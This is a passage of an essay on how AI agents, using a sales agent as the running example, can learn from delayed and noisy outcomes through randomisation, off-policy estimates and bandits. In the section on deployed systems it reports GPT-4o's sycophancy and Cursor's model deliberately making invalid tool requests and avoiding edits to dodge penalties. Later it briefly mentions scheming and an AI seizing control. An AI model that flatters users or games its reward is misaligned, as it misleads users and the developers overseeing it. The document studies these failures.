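A policy that has almost settled on one action learns nearly as slowly. If 1% of leads, or two a month, still got a standard follow-up by chance, the company would need more than a century to detect the 2-point harm. Learning also slows in the equation from Rad and colleagues, because p²(1 − p)² approaches zero as p approaches 1. In their model, once an action's probability reaches exactly zero, it stays there even if the reward becomes perfectly accurate.

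An agent can also get stuck by giving up on a good action. Suppose it tries a new kind of webinar on 20 leads and will drop the idea if two or fewer sign. If the webinar's long-run signing rate is 22.5%, 5 percentage points better than the usual approach, it still has a 14% chance of failing this trial. A webinar that is exactly as good as the usual approach has a 29% chance. If the agent drops the webinar, it gets no more evidence and never finds out that it was unlucky. But if a bad webinar starts well, the agent keeps using it and gets more results, which can eventually correct the mistake.

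Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who avoid actions that turned out badly become biased against new and risky actions, even if they have no dislike of risk. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. For example, suppose that pursuing very large buyers wins a $1 million deal 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. The average is $10,000 per lead, compared with $1,750 from closing 17.5% of ordinary leads at $10,000 each. But there is an 82% chance that the first 20 attempts all fail, and an agent that judges by those results will go back to the ordinary leads.

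The bias remains even if the agent only cuts back on an action that starts badly. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives the example of a learner who tries an action twice. The payoffs vary around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two average more than 0, the learner tries the action ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The average of all the payoffs has an expected value of −0.141 and is below zero 58.7% of the time. This happens because more trials dilute a good start than a bad one. An initial average of +1 falls to an expected +0.17 after ten more trials, but an initial average of −1 rises only to an expected −0.67 after one more.

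Learners who use Bayes' rule, which allows for small samples, do better. If they start with an accurate idea of how good such actions usually are, their beliefs are right on average. But Denrell proves that, when payoffs and starting beliefs are normally distributed, most of these learners still end up underestimating the action, while a minority overestimate it by a larger amount.

According to Denrell and March, learning more slowly reduces the hot stove effect because the agent keeps trying actions that started badly. But it also keeps trying actions that really are bad. Developers can instead have the agent occasionally retry actions it has rejected.

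### Lessons from results the agent didn't affect

Levitt and March use the term superstitious learning for cases where experience feels instructive but the learner has misunderstood how actions and outcomes are connected. This often happens when results hardly depend on what anyone does. In very good times almost any routine succeeds, so a firm becomes committed to the routines it happened to be using at the start. In very bad times no routine works, so the firm keeps replacing the ones it has.

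If its baseline is out of date, a trained agent can mistake the effect of a boom or slump for the effect of its own actions. Suppose a boom raises the closing rate from 17.5% to 25% whatever the agent does, and the developers still subtract last year's 17.5% from each outcome. Every action then gets an average credit of 7.5 points. Over many leads this cancels out, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. But in a small batch, the action the agent happened to take most often becomes more likely in the next batch. In a slump the average credit is negative, so the agent tends to move away from whatever it has just been doing.

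Updating the baseline more often helps, but Levitt and March point out that a target can adapt too quickly. It then stays so close to current performance that beating it is almost a matter of chance.

Practice can also make a poor choice look right. Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which practice gives an organisation good results with an inferior procedure, so it never gains enough experience with a better one. If the sales agent has given thousands of demonstrations and hardly any webinars, even a fair experiment may favour demonstrations. The experiment would measure which works better now, but not which would work better after equal practice. Levitt and March add that switching quickly between procedures makes the trap more likely, while learning quickly within a new procedure makes it less likely.

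Weak evidence can let bad habits persist for a long time across whole industries. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising. They argue that this happens because what advertising earns is hard to measure, so firms face little pressure to correct their spending.

### What happened in deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal,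 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, a randomised comparison in which a small number of users got the new model, and they seemed to like it. Automated evaluations also looked good, although none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

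OpenAI called the decision to release the GPT‑4o update "the wrong call". It now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI compared the two models in a randomised A/B test, so confounding can't explain why the test missed the sycophancy. The test measured whether users liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. The GPT-4o case therefore illustrates a poor short-term proxy. It doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a model on delayed outcomes, because OpenAI didn't use any. We also don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and described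 its explanation as an early assessment.

A smaller bias took OpenAI much longer to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually found that a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing creature words. When it compared answers to the same problem with and without those words, the answers with them scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

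OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Yet during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the personality as with it. OpenAI suspects that it strengthened the habit by using the model's own answers as examples in later training. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when the company found the cause, so it picked up the habit too. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a sales agent could just as easily learn to offer discounts just because they had accompanied good sales pitches.

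Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on the responses of live users and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had been discarding every example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, for instance, a task that the model solves 30% of the time has an expected reward of −0.4, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

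The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Cursor could catch such problems quickly because users usually respond to an edit within an hour. If a sales agent learned to avoid difficult buyers, six months could pass before its sales figures showed the effect, and by then its developers might have trained many more versions on the same faulty reward.

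### When noise does no lasting harm

Noise is a minor problem if it is unbiased, outcomes are plentiful and the agent makes many small updates. Jackson and colleagues say their reward is noisy and training needs large batches of data to make progress, but they have billions of tokens of user interactions for each update. They improved a model called Composer 1.5, and in A/B tests users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

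Cursor has even more feedback for Tab, a model that suggests code as programmers type. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to ZenML (2025), and Cursor can update it on users' reactions within two hours. After this training, users accepted suggestions at a 28% higher rate. The model also made 21% fewer suggestions, so some of that increase presumably came from withholding weak ones.

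The sales agent could use small updates too. Suppose that each month it compares the new follow-up rule with the old one on 100 leads each. A single month's estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points. If the agent keeps a running estimate and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new result, the typical error eventually falls to

5.5 × √(α / (2 − α)) points.

With α = 0.1, the error is 1.3 points, and the evidence behind the estimate is on average nine months old, plus the six months each deal takes to close. With α = 0.02, the error is 0.55 points, small enough to identify a 2-point gain with confidence. But the evidence is on average more than four years old, so the estimate is useful only if buyers still respond to the rule as they did then.

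## Randomisation and record-keeping that make effects measurable

If developers randomise some of a software agent's choices and save the probability of each one, they can use those probabilities to remove the confounding caused by the agent's own targeting, even if nobody recorded what the targeting relied on. These probabilities are usually unavailable for a person's choices. For example, a salesperson who offers a buyer a demonstration usually can't say how likely she was to do something else.

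### Choosing at random and saving the odds

Suppose the sales agent still favours strong leads, but never with certainty. It handles each lead as follows:

1. The agent judges the lead from its exchanges with the buyer. It sets the probability of a demonstration at 80% if the lead looks strong and 20% if it looks weak.
2. A random-number generator makes the choice with that probability.
3. The software saves the probability, the choice, and what the buyer actually received.
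4. When the deal closes or fails, an analyst divides the outcome by the saved probability of the action that the lead got.

The last step is a case of the importance weighting described earlier. Let eᵢ be the saved probability of a demonstration for lead i. The estimated closing rate if all n leads had a demonstration is

E[Y(1)] ≈ (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ / eᵢ,

where the sum covers only the leads that got one. For standard follow-ups, the analyst divides by 1 − eᵢ instead.

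On average, 1,000 leads would produce the same sales as in the earlier example, where demonstrations seemed to raise the closing rate by 12.4 points. To correct that estimate, we divide each group's sales by the probability that its leads received the follow-up they got. The 108 sales to strong leads and 4 to weak leads after a demonstration then count as 108/0.8 + 4/0.2 = 155, or 15.5% of all leads. The 30 sales to strong leads and 20 to weak leads after a standard follow-up count as 30/0.2 + 20/0.8 = 175, or 17.5%. The estimated effect of demonstrations is therefore −2 points, which matches the true effect.

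The analyst doesn't need to know which leads were strong, because strength influenced the choice only through the saved probability. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that unconfoundedness holds by construction when a system randomises its actions according to a known rule. If nobody saved the probabilities, the analyst must estimate them from the records. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) warns that very small estimated probabilities make the result too noisy, while cutting them off at a minimum introduces bias. Estimated probabilities also bring back the original bias if the records omit how strong the leads were.

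The random-number generator has to be separate from the language model. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, each model's least-chosen server came up between 0.1% and 3.4% of the time, instead of 25%. Changing the sampling settings or letting models reason at length did not fix such biases. Strong models could, however, turn a supplied random number into a choice with roughly the right odds. If developers ask a model to choose an action 80% of the time and log its probability as 80%, the logged figure may therefore be wrong.

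*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines the probability of an action as the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it. Many different emails can offer the same demonstration, so developers need more than the probability that the model gave to the email it wrote. It is easier to draw the action at random first and then have the model write the email.

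How much to randomise is a trade-off. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) tests a system with ten possible actions and sets a minimum probability for each:

| Minimum probability of each action | Effective sample size for the least-tried action | Average loss compared with the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 0.040 |
| 1% | 222 | 0.199 |
| 5% | 1,062 | 0.910 |

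Raising the minimum fiftyfold gave about 27 times as much information about the least-tried action, at about 23 times the cost. Developers can improve on this by exploring some alternatives more than others. For their customer-support bot, Karampatziakis and colleagues ranked the candidate actions and based each action's probability on its rank, so plausible alternatives got more trials than poor ones.

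An agent can also randomise several steps of the same sale. If separate coin flips decide whether a lead gets a demonstration and whether it gets a discount, about a quarter of the leads get both, a quarter get neither, and the rest get one. Every lead helps to measure both effects, so the second experiment needs no extra leads unless one action changes the effect of the other. The agent can use the same records to test whether a discount works better after a demonstration, but detecting such a difference takes about four times as many leads as detecting an equally large effect of one action.

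Randomising the agent's choices leaves some problems unsolved. A manager may overrule the choice after a phone call, and if the analyst then groups leads by what they received, the manager's knowledge confounds the comparison. The demonstrations still take engineers' time that other leads need. Outcomes are also as scarce as before. With probabilities of 80% and 20%, the estimate from 1,000 leads has a typical error of 2.8 percentage points, even if the analyst compares only leads with the same saved probability. Equal probabilities would reduce the error to 2.2 points, which is still larger than the effect.

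### Randomising groups, regions and weeks

To learn whether an agent is worth having at all, a company can keep a permanent holdout, a random group of leads that the agent never handles. Randomising choices within the agent's work cannot answer this question. Long comparisons matter because effects change. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Facebook stopped sending people irrelevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. At Pinterest, a badge on the app raised daily use by 7% soon after the test began, but only 2.5% in the long run. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, although one survey of 13 organisations found that most of their tests last two weeks or less.

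A holdout gives a fair comparison only if the agent doesn't affect the leads in it. Salespeople might give those leads extra attention to make up for the agent's absence, or copy its best emails, and either would make the agent look less useful than it is. Shrinking the holdout from half the leads to a tenth also increases the time needed to detect a 5-point effect from ten months to about 28.

If leads compete for the same engineers, the company can randomise whole regions instead. It pairs regions with similar past sales, tosses a coin to decide which region in each pair gives demonstrations, and compares the closing rates. Competition for engineers then doesn't bias the comparison, as long as each region has its own engineers and few buyers deal with two regions. If a region without demonstrations lends engineers to a neighbour, its sales may fall, making demonstrations look more effective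 than they are.

Randomising whole regions, as in eBay's test, provides less information than randomising the same number of leads individually. Suppose the company has 20 regions with ten leads a month each, and the outcomes within a region have a correlation of 0.01. After a year, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 if the company had randomised each lead separately.

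A company with only one team of engineers can switch the whole team between policies, for example by tossing a coin each Monday. This design, called a switchback, assumes that one week's policy doesn't affect the next week's results. Suppose a new rule rushes engineers to the current week's leads. This raises that week's closing rate by 2 percentage points but leaves a backlog that lowers the next week's rate by 2 points. If weeks with and without the rule alternate, the experiment will show a gain of 4 points, even though using the rule every week would gain nothing.

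Leaving out the first days after each switch reduces this error if the backlog clears quickly. A six-month sale is harder because it would span about 26 switches. The company would have to keep each lead on the policy in force when it arrived, and so run both policies side by side. The design is easier to use for quick results such as replies.

### Random encouragement

Sometimes an agent can recommend an action but not take it. Suppose only salespeople can offer discounts. The agent can recommend a discount for a random half of the leads, and chance then influences the discount without fully deciding it. Let Z be 1 if the agent recommended a discount and A be 1 if the salesperson offered one. The estimated effect of the discount is

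(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]).

If salespeople offer discounts to 60% of the leads with a recommendation and 20% of the others, the recommendation changes whether 40% of leads get a discount. If it raises the closing rate from 17.5% to 19.5%, the discount raises the closing rate among those leads by 2/0.4 = 5 points. Economists call the recommendation an instrument. This estimate applies only to leads whose discount depended on the recommendation, so it may not hold for buyers who would get a discount either way.

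The method assumes that a recommendation never makes a salesperson less likely to offer a discount, and that it affects the sale only through the discount. If the recommendation also reminds the salesperson to call, and the call alone adds 1 point to the closing rate, the estimate will be too high by 1/0.4 = 2.5 points. Weak encouragement magnifies random error in the same way, so detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,000 leads per arm if the agent could assign discounts itself, but nearly 6,000 if it can only recommend them.

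Analysts can use the same calculation when managers overrule the agent, with the agent's random choice as the instrument. The analyst takes the difference in average outcomes between leads randomly chosen for a demonstration and the other leads, then divides it by the difference in the share of each group that received one. If 90% of the chosen leads and 10% of the others get a demonstration, the divisor is 0.8. The software therefore has to record both the agent's random choice and what each lead actually received.

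### More information from each outcome

Part of the luck in an experiment comes from differences between leads that existed before the agent acted. An analyst can remove some of it by adjusting each outcome for an earlier measurement X, such as the buyer's spending last year:

adjusted Y = Y − θ(X − average X).

Choosing θ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) makes the variance of the adjusted outcome as small as possible. It becomes

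σ²(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between X and Y. If r is 0.7, the experiment needs only about half as many leads. The adjustment introduces no confounding, because chance gives both arms the same expected X.

The saving is smaller when the outcome is whether a lead buys, because that is hard to predict. Knowing which leads are strong gives r² = 0.11, so the test of the follow-up rule would need about 5,300 leads per arm instead of 5,900. As with the opening emails, the analyst must use only measurements from before the action.

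Other experiments can help too. Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate towards the average result of similar experiments:

shrunken estimate = B × own estimate + (1 − B) × average, with B = τ² / (τ² + s²).

τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across experiments, and s is the standard error of the new experiment's estimate. Suppose the true effects of past changes averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A three-month test has a standard error of 3.2 points, so B is 0.28, and an apparent gain of 8 points shrinks to 2.2. Shrinking the estimate corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking the best-looking result. It also understates the occasional idea that really is worth 8 points, and it misleads if the new idea is unlike the earlier ones.

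A company running related experiments also has to decide how to divide leads among them. Chou shows that when a company adopts changes at the usual significance thresholds, the average return per case falls as an experiment gets larger. Spare cases are therefore more useful in a new experiment than in one that is already large enough. This assumes that the company has more ideas as promising as those it is already testing.

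### Calibrating ordinary records against experiments

A company that cannot experiment on everything can learn how its ordinary records relate to experimental results. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* tests this approach on 998 experiments at Meta, which give 2,226 results because many measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases. A model trained on past experiments predicts how many extra conversions (purchases or other desired actions) each dollar of advertising causes.

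The accuracy depends heavily on what the model knows about each campaign. R² is the share of the variation in experimental results that the predictions explain, for campaigns that the model did not see in training:

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Raw count of purchases and other conversions within 7 days of clicking the ad, per dollar | 0.19 |
| Model with the campaign's settings, such as budget and audience | 0.35 |
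| Model with settings and the average outcome among people eligible to see the ad | 0.46 |
| The same model with the 7-day count added | 0.85 |
| Model with all available information | 0.88 |

By itself, the 7-day count overstated the average effect by a third, and by a factor of two for travel companies, because it included people who would have bought anyway. But campaigns with high counts usually also had large true effects, and the model learned to estimate the true effect from the count.

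The predictions also led to better decisions than the raw counts. *PIE* considers an advertiser who continues a campaign only if each dollar brings in enough extra conversions. Across different thresholds and outcomes, decisions based on the model differed from those based on the experiment about 8–12% of the time, compared with 12–20% for decisions based on the raw counts. These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers calculated its inputs and the experimental results from the same people. They expect this to matter little, since the median experiment had 7.4 million users.

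The approach needs many experiments. R² was only 0.37 when the model was trained on 50 experimental results, and it took 400 to reach 0.72. R² was 0.72 for advertisers that were not in the training data, compared with 0.87 for those that were. On campaigns from early 2020, a model trained on 2019 campaigns had an R² of 0.60, while one trained on other 2020 campaigns reached 0.81.

The sales company could never run enough experiments to train such a model. A developer that supplies agents to hundreds of companies might be able to, if the companies share their results. It would still have to keep running experiments as its agents and their markets changed.

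### Doubly robust estimates

Developers with saved probabilities can combine them with a model that predicts outcomes. Let m(x) be the predicted closing rate with a demonstration for a lead with recorded features x. The doubly robust estimate starts with the prediction for every lead, then uses the demonstrated leads to correct it:

E[Y(1)] ≈ (1/n) × Σ [m(xᵢ) + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / eᵢ].

Suppose the model ignores lead strength and predicts a 22.4% chance of a sale for every lead. Strong leads that got a demonstration produced 108 sales instead of the predicted 89.6, and weak ones produced 4 instead of 22.4. Dividing these errors by 0.8 and 0.2 gives +23 and −92, for a total of −69 sales per 1,000 leads. The estimate is therefore 22.4 − 6.9 = 15.5%, which is correct even though the model's predictions were badly wrong.

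The estimate is also protected if the probabilities are wrong but the model is right, because the model's errors then average zero. If the records omit the leads' strength and nobody saved the probabilities, however, both the model and the probabilities are wrong. The analyst would use e = 50% for every lead, the corrections would cancel out, and the estimate would stay at 22.4%.

Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, use a simulation of debt collection to show how unrecorded facts can distort estimates of an action's effect. Each simulated world has a million loans, and a lender can message, phone or visit borrowers, with or without offering a discount. In some worlds, facts missing from the records, such as how hard a borrower finds it to pay, affect both the lender's choice and the repayment. Doubly robust estimates were usually accurate without this hidden influence, but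 with it their confidence intervals mostly missed the true value. Several methods agreed closely with one another and still underestimated the effect of home visits by about a fifth.

In a simulation by Prado and colleagues, home visits were the best policy when judged by the cash that borrowers paid, but estimates from the ordinary records failed to identify them as best in nearly every run with hidden influence. The simulated lender made 8% of eligible decisions at random. Estimates from those decisions alone avoided the large error, but their confidence intervals were about three times as wide, so the best policy often remained uncertain. The simulation isn't calibrated to any real lender, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how common they are.

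Evaluating an agent that takes many steps is harder still, and Frauen and colleagues list several unsolved problems. An agent's early choices affect what it sees later. If it had searched for different documents before writing to a buyer, for example, it might have found a price list that appears nowhere in the log. Confounders can also change from one step to the next, as the example of warm replies showed. Each possible message appears in only a few situations, which leaves little overlap. Finally, learning the outcome of a changed step may require running the whole task to the end, which is expensive. Saving probabilities helps with the confounding, but it doesn't supply outcomes for messages the agent never sent.

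### Bandit algorithms for late outcomes

An experiment that splits leads evenly gives half of them the worse action until it ends. A bandit algorithm changes the split as results come in. In Thompson sampling, a common version, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws one value at random from each range, and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose a quarter's results put the follow-up rule 2 points ahead with a standard error of 3.2. If the company had no earlier evidence, the rule would have about a 73% chance of being better, so the algorithm would use it for about 73% of new leads.

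When outcomes take months, the algorithm has nothing to learn from at first. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for podcast recommendations at Spotify. The reward is the number of days on which someone listens to a podcast during the 60 days after finding it. The method learns from older podcasts how early listening relates to later listening. It then updates its estimate for a new podcast every day and tracks how uncertain that estimate is.

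In simulations with data from 200 podcasts, the method did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that could see all 60 days immediately. An algorithm that looked only at whether people came back on the second day kept making poor choices. Waiting for the full 60 days worked eventually, but not when new podcasts kept replacing old ones. Without knowledge from older podcasts, the method did about as badly as waiting.

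Zhang and colleagues also tested a model that used early listening data, in a two-month experiment on hundreds of millions of Spotify users. The comparison group got recommendations from a model that ignored listeners who had found a podcast in the past 60 days and gave new podcasts a standard score. For recently released podcasts, the new model raised the number started per recommendation by nearly 30% and the minutes listened over 60 days by more than 50%. Across all podcasts, listening minutes rose by over 10%, although people started slightly fewer podcasts.

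The version in the live test ranked podcasts by their estimated value and did not deliberately explore, because Spotify's product team had other priorities. The gains therefore support learning from partial outcomes but are not evidence for Thompson sampling. A sales agent would also have less to learn from, because no part of a sale arrives early.

Like the self-confirming policies described earlier, a bandit algorithm collects little new evidence about actions it now rarely chooses. Its probability of choosing each action also changes from month to month. Developers need to record these probabilities at each decision and set a minimum probability for every action they may want to evaluate later.

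### What experiments cost

While the company tests the follow-up rule on half the leads, it loses two sales a month, whichever rule is better, because 100 leads get the one that is 2 percentage points worse. Over a full five-year test, it would lose nearly 120 sales. If it instead stopped after six months and adopted whichever rule was ahead, it would lose 12 sales during the test and have about a one-in-five chance of choosing the wrong rule, which would lose it four sales a month from then on. The expected loss over the same five years is about 50 sales, ignoring the wait for results. The shorter test is better if the aim is to sell more, although the company will be much less sure why its sales changed.

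Randomisation can also burden people who may not know they are in an experiment. Choosing at random between two polite emails seems harmless, and companies routinely change their emails without asking anyone. Random discounts are more contentious because some buyers pay more than others purely by chance. In debt collection, a random choice could send someone to a struggling borrower's home. The reward in *JUBILEE* leaves out the borrower's welfare, so an agent that learned from it would be rewarded for such a visit if the borrower paid.

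One defence of randomising is that when nobody knows which action is better, choosing at random treats people no worse than guessing would. That defence weakens as evidence grows that one action does harm, and it doesn't remove the need for consent when the stakes are high. An agent that designs its own experiments could run thousands without anyone considering these questions. Its developers could limit it to actions the company would be willing to take openly and require a person to approve anything that affects prices, credit or health, but these limits would leave some of the most important effects unmeasured.

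Some decisions happen only once, such as whether a software company should replace its licences with subscriptions. If the company tossed a coin to decide, it would still have only one outcome, which the economy or a rival's new product could easily explain. It could instead move its regions to subscriptions in random order and compare those that have switched with those still waiting, until the last region switches. But if customers everywhere expect the change, those in the waiting regions may delay their purchases and distort the comparison.

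A developer whose agent advises many software companies could have it suggest subscriptions to a random half of them. That would measure the average effect of the advice on those companies, provided they don't compete for the same customers. It would not show whether subscriptions were the right choice for any one company.

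## Whether agents can learn long tasks without crediting delayed outcomes

So far the sales agent has had to learn to sell from its own deals, but people don't usually learn a job that way. A new salesperson can already write a clear email and read a contract, and her colleagues explain much of the rest before she closes her first deal. Researchers disagree about whether agents can learn long tasks in a similar way. If they can, the difficulty of crediting delayed outcomes will hold them back much less.

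### The case that slow feedback is a serious limit

AI researcher Nathan Lambert puts himself "slightly on the side of pessimism" in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025). At the time, models in training produced 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per maths or coding problem. The tasks people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million tokens, and some, such as scientific experiments, might give no result for hours or days.

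In Lambert's optimistic case, developers keep applying one final reward to every token, and this still works for much longer tasks. They also learn to train a model on attempts made by its earlier versions, because slow attempts finish after the model has changed. As a precedent, he notes that researchers once expected maths and coding to need a separate score for each step, but simpler methods succeeded.

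Lambert is doubtful because he thinks this research is becoming too much like complex robotics, where end-to-end reinforcement learning isn't the leading method. He also thinks developers may not know how to set up rewards that make a model much better at long tasks. Reinforcement learning has needed many attempts at similar problems, often in parallel, which is less often possible for harder tasks. He also worries that when rewards are rare, training can change a model's intermediate steps in ways that are hard to detect.

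Since then, the number of attempts needed has proved a bigger obstacle than the length of the task. The AppWorld model described earlier learned tasks of dozens of turns from a single final reward, but it needed 259,200 attempts. Cursor reports that its Composer 2.5 model is better than Composer 2 at sustained work on long tasks, and attributes the improvement to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. Neither result required waiting months for an outcome such as a customer's decision.

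In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) compares research on making AI systems behave as people intend with other work that is hard to judge. A company can eventually tell whether a business strategy made money. But training on such results can take a lot of serial time, which can't be shortened by doing more things at once, and there may be few results to train on.

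Cursor could make 1,000 successive updates in about seven months at a rate of one every five hours. If the sales company waited six months for the results of each update before making the next, 1,000 updates would take 500 years. It could avoid the wait by training on old deals, but those deals reflect the behaviour of earlier versions. Jackson and colleagues, who train Composer, try to avoid using data from older versions even when the delay is only hours. They say such data makes training harder and makes it more likely that training will strengthen a behaviour past the point where it helps.

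Carlsmith thinks developers may avoid the problem by training AI on tasks with clear, quick measures of success until its skills carry over to tasks without them. He warns that this might require much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme, meaning to hide their own aims from their developers.

### An objection from the Moon landing

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay argues that Carlsmith exaggerates the difficulty, since people went to the Moon without having trained on earlier Moon landings. The commenter imagines an owner who gives an AI an account holding $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from it. She would wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing the button, so that any law-breaking had time to come to light. She would need to hire competent lawyers and accountants, but she wouldn't need to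 understand the AI's strategy. The commenter says that if scarce data made this impossible, a person couldn't set out to make $1 billion and succeed either.

The promise of a reward gives the AI a reason to make money but doesn't teach it how. The commenter explicitly assumes that the AI can already make and carry out long-term plans, which is the ability that developers would have to produce somehow. The objection does establish that a mind can succeed at a long task without having practised that particular task. It doesn't establish that today's training methods can build such a mind. (The commenter isn't recommending the scheme, and expects it to work only until the AI takes control for itself.)

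The landing example also supports the objection more strongly than the $1 billion example. Engineers already knew the physics, and they could test a rocket engine on the ground and fly parts of the mission before attempting a landing. Someone trying to make $1 billion can check less in advance. Many people try and very few succeed, so the existence of billionaires doesn't prove that any of them knew beforehand what would work.

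### Training on the parts of a long task

Developers can copy the Moon programme's approach by training an agent on short tasks they can check, then letting it combine them. Lambert suspects that OpenAI did this with Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI said it had trained the product on "real-world tasks requiring browser and Python tool use", using the same methods as for its earlier reasoning model, o1. Lambert infers that training made the model more reliable at the individual tasks, and that prompting and longer running times produced the full reports. He bases this on OpenAI's brief description, which doesn't rule out rewards for complete reports.

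Getting better at short steps can greatly raise an agent's success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step fails independently, and any failure ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed at 36% of these tasks. If practice on single steps raises that to 99.5%, it will succeed at 78%, although nobody has rewarded it for a whole task.

Companies already sell such practice tasks for office work. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people in this market for Epoch AI, a research institute. Suppliers build copies of programs such as Excel or a Bloomberg terminal, set tasks such as making a table of revenue by region, and use an automatic grader to check the answers. One supplier's employee said that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for tests, so customers mostly use these copies to train models rather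 than to test them.

However, the grader checks whether the agent completed the task, which may have little to do with whether the business benefits. In a copy of a customer database, it can immediately check whether the agent updated the right record, but not whether the agent should have pursued that customer. An agent could learn to write, schedule and present flawlessly and still spend its time on buyers who would never sign or would have signed anyway.

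A central disagreement is whether practice on short tasks also teaches this kind of judgement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies wouldn't pay to teach models one program after another if they expected the models to learn on the job soon. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds that one supplier, Mechanize, describes each environment as a week's work by an engineer to fix a single weakness in a leading model. This suggests that skills don't carry over very well, but it isn't conclusive because, as Patel acknowledges, even a model that learned quickly would benefit from knowing common programs in advance. A commenter on his essay thinks that enough varied environments could produce a general ability to cope with new situations.

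Developers can test this more easily for sales than for some kinds of research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concerns research tasks on which nobody can measure performance directly, so developers have to predict how well skills learned on easier tasks will carry over. A sale eventually closes or fails. Suppose an agent trained entirely on short tasks closed 27.5% of its leads, and the company's present approach closed 17.5%. By the earlier formula, the company could detect the difference with about 270 leads per arm, which it could collect in under three months and judge six months later. The test would take far fewer deals than training an agent on the deals themselves, because the company would compare two whole policies once, without crediting any single action. It would need many more leads if the advantage were small, and a disappointing result wouldn't show the developers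 what to change.

### What a simulator leaves out

With a simulated buyer like the one described earlier, an agent can practise the whole sale as well as its parts, and learn the result within minutes.

In a simulator, the agent can also repeat the same sale until some attempts succeed. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed want a model to succeed on at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A real buyer would stop replying long before an agent had made that many attempts.

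Copies of software are fairly cheap by the standards of AI companies. Barber and Denain report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack about $300,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and Mechanize estimates that training on one uses another $2,400 of computing. One researcher complained, though, that many of the copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

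People are much harder to simulate than software. Jackson and colleagues say that modelling the user is the hardest part of building a realistic coding environment, and that simulated users inevitably introduce errors. The simulated software also has to be convincing. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment. What it learns there may not carry over to real use.

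Reed makes a more fundamental objection. He thinks a market's reactions don't exist until somebody acts in it, so no simulator can contain them, however intelligent its designer. He compares this to preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning every round, and within five minutes the other players have made his plan worthless.

His argument is convincing for an unfamiliar product or a rival's response to a new strategy. It is less convincing for routine sales, where a company has thousands of past conversations and buyers raise many of the same objections. A simulator is also useful if it ranks approaches correctly more often than chance, even if it mispredicts some buyers.

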